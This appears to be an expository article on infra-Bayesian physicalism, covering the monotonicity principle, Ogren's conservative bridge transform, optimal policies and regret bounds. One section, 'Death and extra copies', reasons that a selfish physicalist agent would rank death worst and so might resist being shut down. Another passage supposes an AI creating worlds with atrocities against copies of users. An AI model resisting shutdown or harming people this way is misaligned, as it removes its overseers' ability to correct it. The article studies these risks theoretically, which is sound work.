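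The principle also rules out strict opponents. In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is L and the other's is −L. If both losses obey the principle, neither loss can depend on which computations the universe runs. Kosoy gives the example of two physicalist AI systems that are supposed to debate each other. They would do better to cooperate in running each debater's program on the input "I won the debate".

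### Death and extra copies

For a selfish agent, death means that the universe stops running the agent's program. This leaves fewer computations realised, so the principle makes death the worst outcome. The agent may consider a life of torture just as bad as death, but never worse. Kosoy and Appel point out that this is a reason to doubt that a selfish agent would let people shut it down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Creating another, disconnected world can never make things worse overall for such an agent.

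Creating another copy of a selfish agent can't make things worse either. Suppose that death is a loss of 10, that one copy of the agent has a loss of 2, and that someone creates a second copy with different experiences and a loss of 8. (Identical copies count only once.) The principle allows some ways of combining the two losses and excludes others:

| Rule | Loss with one copy | Loss with both | Allowed? |
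|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Average | 2 | 5 | No |
| Worst-off copy | 2 | 8 | No |
| 10 minus the copies' total gain over death | 2 | 0 | Yes |

Kosoy and Appel judge an outcome by the agent's best-off copy, taking the minimum loss over all copies. They call this definition somewhat arbitrary. Kosoy later agreed that a sum over programs would also be possible, but considered the minimum less extreme. Under either definition, the agent will never give anything up to prevent the creation of a miserable copy of itself.

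### Four responses

Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that preferences violating the principle seem coherent, and that humans appear to have them, since we can imagine worlds worse than nothing. They offer four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

They start from the idea that humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to be, and it took people centuries to stop treating human minds as special. A theory of human preferences might then have to describe Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe, and perhaps predict which of several copies "I" will experience. This brings back the privileged observer that physicalism was meant to remove. Kosoy has since proposed "transcartesian" agents, which treat their user, but not themselves, as privileged. Their hypotheses specify what the user does and observes, and their losses can depend on these actions and observations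 without obeying the monotonicity principle. The drawback is that they need a bridge rule for the user. Such an agent could come to believe it is in a simulation for reasons a physicalist would reject, although Kosoy argues that the user would find the same reasons convincing.

Alternatively, something may be wrong with the mathematics. One could avoid the principle by keeping only the parts of the transformed belief in which as few computations as possible are realised. Kosoy and Appel rejected this in 2021 because a more precise hypothesis would no longer always give a more precise result, and they expected this to interfere with learning.

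They also suggest that an agent can never be certain that death is final. Suppose that real death is a loss of 10 and torture a loss of 9. If the agent gives a 30% chance to an afterlife with no loss, dying has an expected loss of 7, so the agent could choose death over torture without violating the principle. But this explanation implies that a person who wants to stop existing is really hoping to go on existing somewhere else, which many such people would deny.

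The remaining response is to accept the principle. Kosoy and Appel consider an AI that has learned a user's loss function but applies a version that obeys the principle. They expect the AI's choices usually to be close to what the user wants, because even an agent that sees no harm in suffering has a reason not to create it if it could use the same resources for something good. The AI could go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, or if it created several separate worlds. For example, it might build one world for each user, and Alice's might contain atrocities against a copy of Bob.

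This last example shows that the danger arises even if an agent doesn't like suffering, as long as it gives suffering no weight when something else is gained. A year after publishing the framework, Kosoy wrote that its conflict with human preferences was the strongest objection to it, and that every solution known then meant accepting something philosophically strange.

### Is physicalism to blame?

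*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* argues that the problem is not specific to physicalism. In its example, an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it assumes that the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of people being tortured in the same way. The post also assumes that each additional identical case of torture adds less badness than the last. If badness grew with the square root of the number of cases, and there were already a trillion, one more would add only about half a millionth as much as the first. In the worst case there are no hidden ice creams, so the child's ice cream keeps its full value, and the agent chooses the torture.

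An agent that counted every identical case in full would avoid this conclusion. But a physicalist agent can't count that way, because the number of identical copies isn't well defined in its framework.

Kosoy replies in the comments that the argument also requires uncertainty broad enough to allow that anything could be simulated somewhere. That seems right, since an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent could have a hypothesis that limits what quarks contain, just as it could have one that limits the risk of a stroke. But no hypothesis would let a physicalist agent using the original bridge transform rule out hidden computations. Kosoy conjectures that this feature matters for learning but doesn't know whether it is necessary.

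Another commenter thinks worst-case reasoning goes wrong in places that are already terrible. Random damage to a city nearly always makes it worse, but random meteorites would improve a minefield. The commenter suggests giving a completely randomised world a value of zero and having Murphy push outcomes towards that value from either side. Murphy would then work against anyone trying to build a hell. The commenter had not checked how this would affect the theory's proofs.

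### The conservative bridge transform

In April 2025, Ogren published a repair in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, using mathematics by Kosoy. It resembles the escape that Kosoy and Appel had rejected. Ogren calls the original transform liberal and the new one conservative. The new transform works as follows:

1. Apply the original transform.
2. Keep only the maximal measures, meaning those where no weight can move to a larger α and no weight can be added.
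3. For every function *s* from Γ to Γ, add the measures obtained by replacing *y* with *s*(*y*) and deleting the weight wherever *s*(*y*) is outside α.
4. Add all averages and limits of these measures, and every smaller measure.

Step 2 ensures that the universe runs a program only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must, which is roughly how Kosoy puts it.

Step 3 restores a property that step 2 can destroy. An agent shouldn't be able to know a program's output if nothing in the universe depends on that output. Suppose the physical state leaves computational universes 1, 2 and 3 open. If the agent's belief allows 1 to be correct in this case, it must also allow each of the other two to be correct.

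Ogren calls any belief with this property a computationalist hypothesis, provided that *y* always belongs to α. The conservative transform can produce every such belief, including ones in which a program certainly doesn't run. Mixing or intersecting computationalist hypotheses gives another one. These hypotheses also reflect some dependencies between programs. For example, if a computer will run a simulation exactly when a certain number is prime, then whether the simulation runs depends on the primality test, so the universe must run the test too.

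### What greater precision can add

The repair has a drawback. Ogren illustrates it with a single physical state and two computational universes, which we can think of as the two possible outputs, 1 and 2, of one program.

| The agent's hypothesis | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| The output could be 1 or 2 | The program may or may not run | The program does not run |
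| The output is 1 | The program runs | The program runs |

The second hypothesis is more precise than the first. Its result under the original transform is also more precise, because it keeps only one of the two possibilities. Under the conservative transform, however, its result includes a possibility that the first hypothesis's result excludes.

This matters for an agent that chooses by the worst case. Suppose the program is the torture program, with a loss of 10 if it runs. Under the original transform, the largest expected loss is 10 for both hypotheses. Under the conservative transform, it is 0 for the vague hypothesis and 10 for the precise one. Ruling out possibilities normally can't increase an infra-Bayesian agent's largest expected loss, but it does under the conservative transform.

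A more detailed description of physics can have the same effect. Suppose the agent describes a computer only as "a box on a desk", whatever the program outputs. The conservative transform then implies that the program doesn't run. If the description also includes the screen, which shows the output, the transform implies that the program certainly runs. The original transform allows for the program running even under the cruder description.

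The repair also strengthens the earlier objection about a large prime number that nobody has tested. An agent that learns the number is prime could go from being certain that a distant universe doesn't run the test to being certain that it does.

### What changes when choosing a policy

With the conservative transform, the loss can be any function of *y* and α. The four inequalities about the rooms no longer have to hold, and an agent can prefer death to torture or pay to stop a program from running. A selfish agent can also use any of the rules in the table of copies. If it averages the losses of the simulated copy and the original in the transparent Newcomb problem, its expected loss is $5,995 for leaving the $1,000 and $495,000 for taking both boxes, even if the simulation runs until the payout. It would therefore leave the $1,000, which it took under the best-off-copy rule.

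The repair doesn't change how an agent ranks policies if its loss already obeys the monotonicity principle and is never negative. Such a loss is largest when as few computations as possible are realised, so moving weight to a larger α never lowers the expected loss. It also never takes the measure outside a policy's restriction, even under the fair counterfactual. The conservative transform therefore always keeps a worst-case measure. By this argument, Corollaries 4.3 and 4.5, which match a selfish physicalist agent's losses to a Cartesian agent's, should still hold for the best-off-copy rule.

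Ogren doesn't prove anything comparable to those corollaries for the newly permitted losses. The application to quantum mechanics also needs new work, because several of its proofs use the monotonicity principle. Ogren suggests looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform could satisfy, which would give a better reason for choosing between the two.

Kosoy thinks the old principle still reflects a limit on learning. An agent can learn that the universe runs a program by finding something that depends on the program's output, but no observation can make it confident that nothing anywhere depends on that output. An agent that wants a program not to run can now act on that preference, but any confidence that it has succeeded must come from its hypotheses.

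## Whether a best physicalist policy exists and can be learned

A physicalist agent that uses the conservative transform can have almost any preferences, but it still needs a policy that serves them. The second of the four tests requires that a best policy exists and that the agent's own program can carry it out. An agent that doesn't know its world at the start also has to learn, and nobody has yet shown that a physicalist agent can do this.

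### A best policy for a given program

Kosoy and Appel's definitions allow only finitely many actions, observations and time steps, so an agent has only finitely many policies. Suppose an agent makes three decisions, each between two actions, and gets one of two observations after each of the first two. A policy gives an action for each of 21 histories, including some that record actions the agent would never take, so there are 2²¹ policies, about two million.

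For a given program G, every policy has a definite loss. The agent's belief is a closed and bounded set of measures, so one of the measures that fit the policy must give the largest expected loss. One of the two million losses must then be the smallest, and any policy with that loss is best. (As before, this is useful only if the agent's belief leaves G's output open.)

When all the sets are finite, the bridge transform is continuous, so small changes to a hypothesis make only small changes to these losses. With an unlimited number of steps, there may be no best policy, as in a game where waiting another day always increases the reward. If physical quantities vary continuously, the transform can also jump. For example, a lamp might be slightly brighter when a program outputs 1 than when it outputs 0. The exact brightness reveals the output however small the difference is, so the universe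 must be running the program, but it no longer has to once the difference is zero.

Even when a best policy exists, it may be impractical to find. With five decisions instead of three, the number of policies has 103 digits. Kosoy told Filan that the difficulty depends on the agent's prior, as it does for Bayesian agents. Some priors make the best policy uncomputable, while others make it computable but only with an extremely large amount of computation. With a few very simple priors, it can be computed quickly.

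### Can the agent's own program follow its best policy?

So far the program G has stayed fixed while the policy varied, but an agent's program determines its policy. The loss also depends on the program, because a selfish agent cares about the inputs on which the universe runs G, and the fair counterfactual uses G to determine which histories a policy covers.

Suppose a program goes left, but its best policy would be to go right. If its designer rewrites it to go right, the result is a different program. The world might respond to the new program differently, and the new program's best policy might be to go left. An ideal agent would be a fixed point, a program whose actual policy is the best one for that program.

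Kosoy and Appel found no obvious way to define a physicalist counterpart of AIXI, because the loss refers to the agent's source code and AIXI has none. They considered extending the definitions to agents that no single program describes, but the ideal agent would then have to solve a fixed-point problem, and it isn't obvious that a solution exists.

Their partial answer is an agent that settles for a nearly optimal policy:

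1. The agent obtains its own source code by quining.
2. It searches through policies and calculates the loss each would have for an agent with that source code.
3. It follows a policy whose loss is within some small amount ε of the lowest achievable.

In step 2, the agent supposes that it follows a policy and never runs its own program to check, so it doesn't have to predict itself. Its source code stays the same whatever the search finds, so it also avoids the designer's difficulty. Kosoy and Appel expect the search to work with an unlimited horizon, for any ε above zero, but have not proved it. In the finite setting, the same search should find an exactly optimal policy if the agent can calculate every loss exactly.

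Many different programs could carry out this search, and each would evaluate policies for its own code. Kosoy points out that the theory can therefore give several answers to the same problem. This may even help in problems where an updateless agent does worse than a causal one, because an updateless agent with a different program might do as well. But someone who asks what a physicalist agent should do may first have to say which program it runs.

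Humans don't know their own source code. Kosoy answers that a person who follows the theory carries out a procedure that can have access to its own text. This seems reasonable for someone who cares about the world at large, but it less clearly works for selfish preferences, which would have to refer to the person rather than the procedure.

### Physicalist intelligence

Kosoy and Appel also define a measure of how well a program does by its own standards. Let G* be the policy that G actually follows, and draw another policy π at random from some baseline distribution. The physicalist intelligence of G is:

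*g*(G) = −log Pr[L_pol(π) ≤ L_pol(G*)]

Both losses use G's source code and prior. If a random policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well as G's policy, then G's intelligence is −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. Each halving of that chance adds one bit.

In the three-decision example, suppose all 2²¹ (about two million) policies are equally likely. Under the fair counterfactual, a policy's choices make no difference in the 14 histories that record an action it would not have taken. Every policy therefore ties with at least 2¹⁴ policies, counting itself, so even the best agent can score at most 7 bits.

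Kosoy and Appel suggest using a baseline that favours simple policies. If each extra bit of description halves a policy's probability, a policy that takes 100 bits to describe has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A random draw from the baseline therefore has at least about that chance of doing as well as the policy, so the policy's score can't be much above 100 bits. No program can have infinite intelligence on this measure, though Kosoy and Appel expect that there are programs with arbitrarily high finite scores.

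The score depends on how rare good policies are, not on how much loss they avoid. If the policies that do better are rare enough, an agent could score 10 bits and still lose far more than the best policy would. The score also doesn't measure the accuracy of the agent's prior, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could score highly and still perform poorly in the real world.

### Traps and the missing regret bound

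A regret bound is a limit on how much worse an agent does than it would have done by following the best policy from the start. Learning theorists call a set of hypotheses learnable if an agent can achieve low regret whichever hypothesis is true.

Not every set is learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, a certain opening move takes the agent to Heaven, where it has the lowest possible loss, 0, on every later turn, and any other move takes it to Hell, where it always has the highest, 1. In the other world, the moves have the opposite effects. The agent finds out which world it is in only after its first move, when it can no longer change where it ends up. If it makes the given opening move with probability *p*, its average loss in the long run is 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second,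 so in at least one of them it is 0.5 or more.

An action with irreversible consequences like these is called a trap. The physical world may contain many traps, so no agent can be sure of learning about it safely by trial and error.

No regret bound exists for physicalist agents, even under assumptions that exclude traps. In 2025, Ogren called the lack of a connection to learning theory the framework's biggest remaining gap. Researchers haven't yet settled how to define physicalist regret so that an agent could learn to keep it low.

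In 2022 Kosoy told Filan what a very simple bound might look like. If an agent can do an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, and loses almost nothing by doing it, then its total loss should be about what it would have been if it had known from the start. For example, if an agent loses 10 by pulling the wrong one of two levers, and each lever is equally likely to be wrong, it loses 5 on average by guessing. If it can find out which lever is wrong at a loss of 0.1, it should lose only 0.1. Kosoy expects a similar bound for an agent that can run an informative computation with almost no loss.

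### What a bound would reveal about the fair counterfactual

Kosoy and Appel hope regret bounds will justify the fair counterfactual, which excludes histories whose earlier steps the universe never ran. An extension of the lever example shows why learning depends on this exclusion.

Before choosing a lever, the agent runs two free and reliable tests. If the right lever is the correct one, both tests say "right". But in that world someone also creates a copy of the agent with false memories of two tests that said "left", and lets the copy choose between another such pair of levers. The agent cares about both choices. Here is the expected loss from each way of acting on a memory of "left" twice:

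| Action after remembering "left" twice | Naive counterfactual | Fair counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the left lever | 5 | 5 |
| Pull the right lever | 5 | 10 |

Under the naive counterfactual, the agent chooses for the deceived copy as well as for itself. Pulling the left lever is correct in one world and wrong in the other, so the tests are useless. Under the fair counterfactual, the copy's choice is outside the agent's control, because nobody ran the agent on the step between the two false results. In the worst case, the copy pulls the wrong lever whatever the agent decides. This adds 5 to both rows, and the agent does better by trusting its tests.

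This protection fails if someone runs the copy through both false tests step by step, because the fair counterfactual then covers the copy too and the agent is again indifferent. Any theorem about a revealing experiment would therefore have to assume that nobody does this, or that it matters very little.

A proof that agents using the fair counterfactual achieve low regret under reasonable assumptions would be good evidence for this definition of the counterfactual. Finding that they still have high regret when an experiment reveals the truth at little loss would be evidence against it. But either result would depend on how the best policy is defined. In the problem where an agent presses one of two buttons and then faces Newcomb's boxes, a physicalist agent using the fair counterfactual gets $1,000 and an updateless agent gets $1,000,000. If regret is the shortfall from the best policy according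 to the fair counterfactual, the physicalist agent has no regret, so a low regret bound wouldn't show that it earns less than the updateless agent.

### Learning about computations instead

Kosoy later proposed a definition of learning that avoids physical traps. The agent has a fixed prior about the physical universe and learns only about the outputs of computations. It has three parts:

- **The simulator** is a computer for running thought experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans.
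- **The learner** decides which computations the simulator should run and studies the results. It contains the learning algorithm that Kosoy's definition is meant to judge.
- **The controller** is a computer connected to the outside world, which receives the agent's observations and carries out its actions.

During training, the learner works with the simulator and has no access to outside observations. It then writes a program for the controller, which runs it during deployment. Kosoy requires regret to approach zero as the computing time available for training increases.

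Suppose an agent must choose between a door to Heaven and a door to Hell. If Heaven is behind the left door exactly when some large number is prime, the agent can have the simulator test the number before it touches either door. But if Heaven's location depends on an ordinary physical fact that the agent can't observe first, simulation won't help, and the agent can only choose the door that is more likely to lead to Heaven under its prior. If that probability is 90% for the left door, the agent goes left and ends up in Hell 10% of the time.

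With enough computing time, such an agent would act almost as well as a Bayesian planner that had the same physical prior and could do all the necessary calculations. The controller's program can still respond to observations, so the agent can learn about the world during deployment when its plan makes that worthwhile. But the definition does not protect the agent against a bad physical prior.

Kosoy's definition leaves out the side effects of running simulations, including possible harm to the people simulated, because an agent that had to worry about these effects couldn't experiment freely. Kosoy argues that the training phase is probably fairly safe, since nothing inside the simulator can observe the outside world. The definition also applies a policy only to copies of the learner that are connected to a working simulator, for much the same reason that the fair counterfactual ignores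 false memories.

The learner may choose its experiments at random. If it chose them by a fixed rule, Murphy could make a computation behave well only in the cases the learner samples. Random sampling works only if the agent can neglect very unlikely results, but with enough copies of the agent, even an unlikely result will happen to one of them. The definition therefore tolerates small differences in the probabilities of the agent's choices.

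Kosoy accepts that this departs somewhat from updateless choice. Suppose Omega repeatedly offers a counterfactual mugging based on the output of a computation instead of a coin toss. If Omega uses the same computation every time, the agent eventually learns the output and stops paying, but it keeps paying if Omega uses a new computation each time. This is a sensible compromise between learning and updatelessness, but so far it only defines what a learner should achieve, without a proof that any algorithm achieves it.

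### Regret bounds for Cartesian agents

Learning theory is much more developed for Cartesian infra-Bayesian agents than for physicalist ones. The grain of truth problem is one reason to want such a theory. Suppose two players each try to learn the other's strategy, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some set. A strategy that does well against everything in the set may not be in the set. If both players use strategies like this, each faces an opponent that its hypotheses exclude.

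Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied bandit problems in which each hypothesis assigns every arm a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an adversary may pick any distribution in the set. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended this approach to a wider class of problems. They define regret over *T* rounds as:

regret = *T* × V* − the learner's expected total reward

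Here V* is the highest average reward that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis. If the best arm guarantees 0.6 per round, a learner that earns 5,900 over 10,000 rounds has a regret of 100.

Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent can keep its regret from growing faster than about √*T* in two important types of problem. One is a bandit problem in which the hypotheses have a linear structure. The other has repeated episodes of several steps each, in which the agent's actions affect what happens next. Average regret per round therefore falls towards zero, but their algorithms may take an impractical amount of computation.

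*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case of the linear bandit problem. The learner chooses an arm that looks good on an optimistic estimate and plays it until the outcomes conflict with its current model, then revises the model and chooses again. It needs only about log *T* revisions, and its total regret is roughly λ log *T* + *T*/λ, where the learner chooses λ. Setting λ to √*T* gives a regret bound of about √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound that grows as *T*^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to this one. For a million rounds, *T*^(2/3) is 10,000 and √*T* is 1,000.

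Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. This happens, for example, if the possible outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball. In most of these hard cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm. In one constructed case, finding the best arm is easy for an agent that knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

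Several assumptions behind these results don't hold for physicalist agents. The Cartesian learner can calculate its reward from its own action and observation, but a physicalist agent's loss depends on which computations the universe runs, and the agent may never observe most of them. The agent also has to apply the bridge transform to its hypotheses, and nobody knows how much computation that requires in general.

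The Cartesian problems also come in rounds or episodes. The adversary's behavior can depend on the learner's earlier choices, but the true hypothesis gives the same guarantees in every round, so one bad choice can't ruin all the later ones. This rules out traps like the opening move that leads to Hell, but a physicalist agent has only one universe to learn in.

In a bandit problem, the best arm does not depend on the learner's program, so one can compare different algorithms against the same V*. But a physicalist agent's loss depends on its source code. Replacing its learning algorithm with a better one makes it a different program, which may have a different best policy, so the benchmark for its regret can also change.
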